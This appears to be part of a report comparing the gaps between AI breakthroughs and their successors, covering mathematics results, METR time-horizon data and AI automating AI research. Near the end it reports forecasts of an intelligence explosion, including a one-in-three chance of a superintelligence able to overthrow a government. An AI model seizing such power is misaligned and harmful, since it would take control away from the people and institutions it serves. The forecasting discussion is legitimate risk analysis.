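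| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | about 35 |

AlphaGo Zero counts as a successor capability because it didn't need expert human games to learn from, which allowed DeepMind to move on to chess and shogi within two months. Its ratings show no jump in playing strength. AlphaGo had improved steadily while it still used human games, and it improved more slowly afterwards.

The method took much longer to work outside board games. DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's learning method to mathematical proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In July 2024, 79 months after AlphaZero, AlphaProof and a geometry program scored 28 out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. That was a silver-medal score, one point short of gold. *Nature* published the AlphaProof paper in November 2025,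 according to a timeline kept by the Lean project.

### Sixteen months in mathematics

A year after the silver medal, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a model that scored 35 at the Olympiad, the minimum for gold, and much harder results followed. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit, whereas AlphaProof had needed people to translate the problems and had taken up to three days to solve some of them.

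| Date | Result | Months since the gold medals |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gold-medal scores at the Olympiad | 0 |
| May 2026 | Unit distance conjecture disproved | 10 |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem solved | 14 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI posts 722 manuscripts | 15 |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis proved | 16 |

In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs of points in a plane lying exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Olympiad problems have answers that the organisers already know, but a model that can settle an open conjecture lets its owner learn things that nobody knew.

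The Navier–Stokes problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September, hours after the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted progress he had made with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, on related questions. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution on 20 November, about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

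OpenAI's October manuscripts contained 377 results, by Quanta Magazine's count. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. Most of the results came from a single prompt. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between these results and the work on the Riemann hypothesis, for which Alpöge guided Anthropic's model Claude for months. The November proof is therefore weaker evidence than the October results of what a model can do alone, but stronger evidence of what an expert can do with one.

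Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns a function closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

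No one can yet read the proof in any useful sense. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Like the 82-ton Mike device, the proof showed that something could be done, but in a form that was hard to use. The comparison is only partial, because mathematicians can rely on a theorem without understanding its proof. It will take longer to extract the proof's new ideas, which other work could build on.

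The interval again depends on which events are chosen. The interval from the gold medals is 10 months to the first important new result and 16 months to the Riemann hypothesis. Counting from the silver medal of July 2024 adds a year to both. All four intervals are shorter than the 32 months China took to get from its atomic bomb to its hydrogen bomb.

### From 5% to 97.6%

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult math problems, covers almost the same period. When Epoch AI launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI then declared the level saturated, meaning it was too easy to distinguish between the best models.

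Steady improvement in a model's underlying ability can produce a rise in its percentage score that looks as sudden as this one. A score of 5% means odds of 1 to 19 that the model solves a given problem, and 97.6% means odds of about 41 to 1, so the odds rose about 770-fold in 14 months. If they had grown by the same factor every month, about 1.6, the score would have climbed from 20% to 80% in under six months without any change in the pace of improvement. Two scores aren't enough to establish whether growth was that steady, but they do show that a test can go from nearly impossible to nearly solved in just over a year.

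### METR's time horizons

A measure without a ceiling is more useful for tracking how quickly successors follow. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, and a model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR calculated time horizons from 228 software-related tasks until May 2026.

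METR recruited software engineers to attempt each task, typically about four per task, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure. It then ran each AI model on the tasks several times and fitted a curve to the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *p* is the model's chance of success, *α* rises with the model's ability, and *β* measures how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The formula does not include how long the AI takes. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the horizon is the time at which log₂(*t*) equals *α*/*β*.

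| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Best model in March 2025 | early 2025 | about 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models in November 2026 | 2026 | up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

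The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from a forum thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and those for the two Claude models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The last row comes from METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

The table's last two rows are not directly comparable, because METR added harder and longer tasks between the two measurements. The horizon only slightly more than doubled in those nine months, which seems to contradict the 3.6-month doubling time. But Opus 4.6 had come close to the top of the old task set, so its 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon really doubled every 3.6 months, February's best model would have scored about five hours on the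 new tasks, at the very bottom of that interval.

A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows how much this matters. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, Opus 4.6 had made that look much too low. The November figure of up to 27 hours makes it look about right, although the forecast was for the easier tasks.

### What a time horizon leaves out

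The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, the doubling time could also be wrong, but this possible bias remains untested.

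Multiplying the length of a task by the same amount also doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So part of the early growth in time horizons may have reflected the choice of tasks.

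Critics also question what METR's tasks represent. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the chart measures software engineering, although people often share it to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on real internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

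A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's current rate real work would trail the benchmark by about 18 months if the gap stayed constant. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicts, so the delay may be getting longer. One weakness of the comparison is that it derives the METR figures from the models' scores on another index instead of measuring them directly.

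### A new capability or the next point on a curve?

The hydrogen bomb was both a new capability and a break in a trend. At the rate atomic bombs had improved since 1945, matching the Mike device's yield would have taken almost another seven years, though a single-stage bomb could never have reached that yield.

No jump in METR's record comes near that size. The largest step in the table relative to its date is from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which took two and a half months. The horizon was doubling every 135 days in 2025, according to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). At that rate, Opus 4.6 should have reached about seven and a half hours. It reached 12 hours, which is about three months ahead of the trend, but seven and a half hours is well within the margin of error.

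The trend has changed, however. The same post gives a doubling time of around 210 days historically and 185 days in 2024, so the horizon has gone from growing about threefold a year to about tenfold. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures around the time of the first reasoning models, in 2024. These models learn by reinforcement to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4. There is therefore a good case for counting reasoning models as a successor in their own right, one that sped up the trend rather than producing a one-time jump.

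The faster growth could still be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer grow faster than the total. A tenfold yearly rise means a doubling every 3.6 months, so the November update shows no sign of that slowdown yet.

With only a few data points, it is hard to tell a one-off jump from a lasting change of pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of recent Anthropic models and found that a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, fitted quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone. Results from several more models would settle the question, because the gap from the old trend will keep growing only if the change of pace is lasting.

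Mathematics has no comparable record. Nobody has a scale that runs from Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis, and FrontierMath can no longer measure the best models. Researchers could instead give OpenAI's list of about 4,000 problems to every model released since July 2025. If each model solved a somewhat larger share than the last, the autumn's results would fit a gradual trend. If models before a certain date solved none and the next one solved hundreds, the case for a sudden jump would be stronger. The test would be fair to the older models because their training ended before OpenAI published any of the answers.

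Surprise at a result is poor evidence that AI progress has sped up. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. But a theorem is either proved or not, so even steadily improving AI produces no proof until it is able enough to complete one. The forecasters could have badly misjudged how much ability the proof required, even if AI was improving at the same speed as before.

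Yudkowsky's point about selection is stronger. In the earlier results, AI may have solved only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. The seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000, were also chosen in advance. Six were still open in August 2026, and AI helped to solve at least two of them in the next three months. Those six are close to a fair sample, unlike a list of famous successes, though the sample is very small.

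Yudkowsky also compares the proof to a company's announcement that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, well short of weapons grade. The worry is that the same production line will keep enriching it. This would be serious for uranium, because more than four-fifths of the enrichment work is done by the time it reaches 15%. Nobody knows whether a similar share of the work in AI is already done. The comparison assumes that the AI methods will extend to anything with a definite test, which Yudkowsky thinks includes improving AI.

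### Driverless cars and household robots

The interval varies, and for driverless cars it was almost 13 years. In November 2007, six driverless cars completed the Urban Challenge, a race held by the American defence research agency DARPA on the streets of a disused air base, where they had to follow the rules of the road among other traffic. In October 2020, the Google offshoot Waymo began offering the public taxi rides with no one at the wheel in Phoenix, Arizona.

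| First demonstration | Later capability | Months |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol (March 2016) | AlphaGo Zero learns without human games (October 2017) | 19 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | First reasoning model (September 2024) | 18 |
| Olympiad gold medals (July 2025) | Unit distance conjecture disproved (May 2026) | 10 |
| Driverless cars finish the Urban Challenge (November 2007) | Public driverless taxi service (October 2020) | 155 |

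The next successor would be a car that can drive itself anywhere a person can. It has not arrived after more than six years. Waymo has expanded city by city, and at the end of 2025 it had only about 2,500 cars.

Household robots have advanced even more slowly. In 2010 researchers in Berkeley had a robot fold 50 towels it had never seen before. It succeeded every time but took about 25 minutes per towel. Fifteen years later, robots still could not do the laundry alone. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, but planned to have a person operate it remotely for chores it had not yet learned.

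Part of the reason is reliability. A model that solves one open problem in eleven is valuable to mathematicians because they can discard the failures, but a car that completes one journey in eleven is useless, and one that completes 99 in 100 is still dangerous. METR's formula gives a rough idea of how much a model's time horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. If the same curve continued, its horizon at 99% would be about 30 seconds.

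If the best model now completes a task half the time, reaching 99% would take about eight more doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is about two and a half years, and reaching 99.9% would take more than three and a half. The curve may well not hold so far from the data, especially as Nguyen and Fithian found it unreliable for short tasks. Even so, the calculation suggests that requiring high reliability can lengthen a gap from months to years, though not by itself to the 13 years that driverless taxis took.

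The rest comes from how slowly results arrive in the physical world. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games against itself in days, and each game ended with a clear winner. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road, so a company needs an enormous amount of driving to show that its cars are safer than human drivers. Simulated driving helps only to the extent that it represents rare events accurately. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about real-world feedback, which applies least to mathematics, where the only feedback needed is a correct proof.

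AI research lies somewhere between the two. A laboratory can check within hours or days whether a change makes a small model learn faster, but it may take much longer to find out whether a line of research was worth starting. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks of the second kind from METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR, and its staff found none of them useful.

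## Does AI shorten the wait for its own successor?

An atomic bomb was an essential part of the hydrogen bomb, but it did none of the research needed to develop it. If AI does much of the research on the next AI, that successor may arrive sooner than the gaps between breakthroughs in nuclear weapons and spaceflight suggest.

Aschenbrenner had little data on this in 2024, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures on how much of their own work AI does.

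### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its staff merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company also reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer, but says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

Coding is only part of research. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a broader set of figures, including the share of all the company's research and development that AI does. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its records for July, sorted them into categories, and had Claude rate each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.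 Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and did none of it with full autonomy.

Claude was the judge, which is an obvious weakness. But a lenient judge would probably have inflated the February figure too, so leniency explains the high level better than it explains the rise.

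OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

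OpenAI's figures from November are less flattering. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. So the intern can sometimes do several days' work, but it is not reliable on tasks that take a few hours.

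OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents worth paying for. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the heaviest-using tenth of them went from about $1,000 of agent use a day in early summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. But spending shows how much the researchers use AI, not what they get from it. Popular AI (2026) makes the same objection in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* to another OpenAI figure, which counts the hours agents run rather than what they discover.

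Tests with a fixed goal show what AI can do when success is easy to measure. Anthropic has each new Claude model speed up a program that trains a small AI. The best model made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that real training runs speed up far less, because the test program starts with a lot of room for improvement.

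In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

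The results are worse on ordinary work. In November, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own staff. Its *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### From more research to faster progress

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the effect. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment apart from free use of Claude. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

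Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but less sure that AI assistance accounts for most of it.

Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than its private ones. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a twofold speed-up from AI as a threshold.

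A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger gain in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much larger in three steps:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. AI researchers speed up only the algorithms, which therefore have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
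2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain in algorithms. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times, which gives 4 to 9 times for labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for today is 10 times.

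Genewein and colleagues use growth rates that give about 3.2 in the first step, and so also about 10 for labour. Other estimates of the labour needed to double progress differ a lot.

| Estimate | Speed-up in labour needed to double progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, April 2026 | about 5 times |
| AI Futures Project's model, according to the same post | about 8 times |
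| Cotra, November 2026 | 4 to 9 times at first, about 10 now |
| Anthropic, as the Redwood post interprets it | about 40 times |

Staff at Anthropic now informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which fits Cotra's figure well but is weak support for it. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey, partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

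The growth in code is also hard to interpret. Thomas Kwa of METR, giving a personal view, considers what happens if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If such work took half of a researcher's time, and every piece of code still needs as much of it as before, even instant coding could only double output. An eightfold rise must mean that AI has sped up the other work too, or that engineers now write code they would once have skipped. The second explanation is at least partly true. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes for one class of error, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

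### Computing power for experiments

Researchers usually have to train a model to test an idea, and they never have enough chips. In Cotra's calculation, research speed is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental compute. With the same chips, ten times the labour makes research about 3.2 times faster, and a tenfold gain takes a hundred times the labour. Aschenbrenner allows up to a million times the labour for his tenfold gain, far more than this formula requires. If labour cannot substitute for chips at all, adding researchers stops helping once every chip is in use.

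The usual reply is that compute is growing too, and that better researchers waste less of it. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in August that about a third of the computing power coming online this year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Revenue pays for more, and Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. Better algorithms also mean that each experiment needs less compute.

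METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year. This supports the fast forecast, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

### Work that still needs people

When one part of a job gets faster, the other parts take up a growing share of the time. Computer engineers call the resulting limit Amdahl's law:

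overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

Here *h* is the share of the work that people still do at the old speed, and *s* is how many times faster AI does the rest. If people keep a fifth of the work and AI does the remainder ten times faster, the whole job goes about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would make the job at most five times faster. Anthropic has run into this limit, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

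One reply is that AI will take over the remaining work too. Anthropic now has Claude review proposed code, and calculates that doing so from the start would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. It also tested Claude's judgement by picking 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asking various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the November 2025 model and 64% of the time for the April 2026 model.

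At another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude therefore seems to give a useful second opinion when a researcher is going wrong but a poor one when the researcher is right. To run a project alone, it would have to distinguish between these situations.

Patel instead replies that AI research needs less of this judgement than people think. Mathematicians want new concepts, and AI has so far been much better at proofs than at concepts. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and doesn't much care why. Patel thinks finding such changes resembles the mathematics AI already does well, in which persistence and wide knowledge of neighbouring fields turn up results people had missed. His example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all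 current language models. Researchers invented it in 2017, but a friend of his at an AI company believes they could have done so two years earlier.

The example is suggestive, but it depends on hindsight. Teller also wondered why nobody had thought of the staged hydrogen bomb sooner, but Bethe, who had watched the search, thought it nearly a miracle that anyone had. In its own account, Anthropic accepts that AI may lack the judgement to find such ideas. But it says that these ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up most of the work while progress still depended on the occasional large idea.

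### Ideas that get harder to find

Each improvement in algorithms tends to take more research than the last. AI progress can keep accelerating only if each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to make up for this.

The wait depends heavily on whether each doubling of research speed is quicker or slower than the last, as the AI Futures Project's two models illustrate. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months when each is 30% quicker than the last, as in the original model. They take about 13 years when each takes 20% longer than the last, as in the later model's middle case with only research taste improving.

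In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reply that research effort will grow too fast for this to matter much. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort grows about 25-fold, because the computing power for running AI grows about 2.5-fold and each unit of it does about ten times as much work. On those figures, if AI contributed as much as people in one year, total research effort would be about 13 times larger the next.

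That is a strong argument that research would speed up at first. It is less informative about how long the speed-up would last, because most of the 25-fold growth comes from efficiency gains that researchers have to discover, and these may get harder to find.

### Training time

A better algorithm doesn't help until a model is trained with it, which can take months for a large model. If superintelligence is four model generations after AGI, and each generation takes three months to train and test, the gap would be at least a year even if the research took no time. The AI Futures Project added this kind of delay to its forecasting model in August.

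Developers can avoid part of the delay from training. Many gains come after the main training run, from extra training on particular skills, better tools, or more time for the model to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that such gains amount to a threefold increase in efficiency each year. An algorithm that needs a third of the computing power can also train an equally good model in a third of the time, though companies have tended to use the saving to train a bigger model instead. Training time therefore makes it hard to get from AGI to superintelligence in a few weeks, but it does not rule out getting there in a year.

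### Decisions to pause or regulate

More than half the time between the American atomic and hydrogen bombs passed before Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, and the French programme waited even longer for an order. Faster research would not have shortened either wait. But both governments were waiting because they did not yet want the weapon badly enough to pay for it, whereas AI companies are already paying to develop successors. A similar delay in AI would require someone to stop work that is under way.

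Some of the people in charge of that work say they might want to slow it down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so in September. Anthropic expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thinks this would require several companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts and ends the pause. It also points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. A company that stopped alone would mostly change who was ahead. In the same document where it sets its target for March 2028, OpenAI writes that its reasons for automating research don't necessarily make rapid self-improvement worth pursuing.

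A pause is the only one of these limits whose length people can choose. It could add years to the wait or nothing, and nobody can tell which by measuring AI's abilities.

### The hydrogen bomb with faster research

The three stages of the American programme show how much such limits matter. If waiting, discovery and building follow one another, the total time is:

total = waiting + discovery / *d* + building / *b*

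Here *d* and *b* are the number of times faster discovery and building go. The American stages lasted 54, 13 and 20 months.

| What changes | Waiting | Discovery | Building | Total in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 | 13 | 20 | 87 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 54 | 1.3 | 20 | about 75 |
| The same, with no wait for a decision | 0 | 1.3 | 20 | about 21 |
| The same, with building twice as fast | 0 | 1.3 | 10 | about 11 |

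Making discovery ten times faster would have saved only one year out of more than seven, and instant discovery would have saved one month more. Without the wait for a decision, the same speedup cuts the total from 33 months to about 21. Getting the total below a year would also require faster building.

Faster discovery would have helped the Soviet Union more, because its search lasted about four years. If discovery had been ten times faster, the Soviet time from the start of the high-priority programme would have fallen from about 70 months to 27. The gap between the two countries would have shrunk from about three years to less than six months, because both would still have had to build the bomb.

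The formula illustrates bottlenecks and is not a forecast. The real stages overlapped, and Los Alamos spent part of the 54 months on work it would otherwise have had to do later. Much of the building stage was calculation, which an AI could have sped up. The equivalent stage for AI is mostly training and testing, and it may take a few months instead of 20. That makes a short interval more plausible for AI than for the bomb, as long as existing data centres are enough. If the successor needs new ones, the time to build them would lengthen the interval.

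### A century of progress in a decade

AI that speeds up its own development might speed up other technologies too. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. In this scenario, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. At the same pace, the hydrogen bomb would follow the atomic bomb in under nine months.

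They expect some things to speed up more than others. People would still think and talk at the usual pace, and many institutions would keep to fixed schedules. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would gain most, because researchers in those fields can do much of their work by reasoning or simulation. Particle physics and drug development would gain less, because their experiments are slow or expensive.

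AI would therefore help some of the unfinished cases much more than others. A fusion company could use it to choose a better design but would still have to build the machine and find out whether the hot fuel behaves as expected. A Moon base mainly lacks a customer, and faster research would help only by making the base cheaper.

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), from Los Alamos, examines how faster science would affect defence planning. It describes two clocks, one for weapons development and one for the scientific progress that rivals can draw on. Planners have relied on the two keeping roughly in step. Weapons development is slow. The first American Columbia-class submarine, for example, began construction in 2020 and is due in 2031, and the navy expects to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead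 typically take a decade.

As evidence that AI will separate the clocks, Generous and colleagues extend older trends in three fields:

- **Protein structure.** At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold would not have arrived until the 2070s.
- **Weather simulation.** An AI model ran 45,000 times faster than the traditional method, a gain that faster computers alone would not have delivered until 2045.
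- **Materials.** AI predicted nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which would have taken about 160 years at the earlier rate of 2,500 a year.

These are large gains, but all three are in prediction or simulation, where MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to help most. After AI predicts a material, someone still has to make it and find a use for it.

Jason Pruet, one of the Los Alamos team, extends the submarine example in a later paper for OpenAI, *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's scenario, by 2030 AI makes progress ten times faster in undersea sensing, which matters because a submarine that an enemy can find is a poor deterrent. The ten years to 2040 would then bring a century of progress, reaching a level that planners would otherwise expect in about 2130. That is fifty years beyond what they had expected at the end of the last of the twelve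 planned submarines' service life, and that submarine would not yet have made its first deployment.

The tenfold rate is an assumption chosen to illustrate the problem, and nobody has measured anything like it in undersea sensing. The enemy would also have to build the new sensors and put them in the sea. So the submarines might stay hidden for years after someone worked out how to find them, though probably not for the decades the navy is counting on.

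### Forecasts that disagree

Forecasters have drawn very different conclusions from much the same evidence. Patel said in November that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects automated research to produce so much progress in a single year that AI will match the best experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 and plausibly as early as 2027.

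One reader objected that AI was not nearly that useful in a real job. Patel agreed about ordinary jobs in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), and said he had argued for a year and a half that the models' poor ability to learn holds them back. But his claim is about AI research, where he thinks that weakness matters less.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Kokotajlo discuss the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

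| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion before 2029 | more than 50% |
| Erdil | The same | about 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | median of 2040 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government, if nobody slows down | one in three within a year |

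Christiano's figure comes from *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It is striking because he argued in 2014 that new technologies seldom let a small group take over. He now wants a pause in work on frontier algorithms until safety and security catch up.

The forecasts conflict less than the dates suggest. Erdil can give a 20% chance by 2029 and still have a median of 2040 because he gives a lot of weight to both an early explosion and a long wait. He and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that even the lower one is high enough to need a plan. They differ more about 2027, when Kokotajlo expects superintelligence and Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

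Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the trend is based on only a few months of data and could easily change, particularly if the remaining tasks are the ones that need judgement.

The speed of progress in mathematics did a lot to change Patel's mind. Two years ago he asked Amodei why language models could not combine knowledge from different fields to make discoveries. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours.

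That is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume slow progress on well-defined problems, but it does not measure how much AI speeds up its own development. Mowshowitz mentions that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's main estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times, though its lowest alternative estimate is 1.1.
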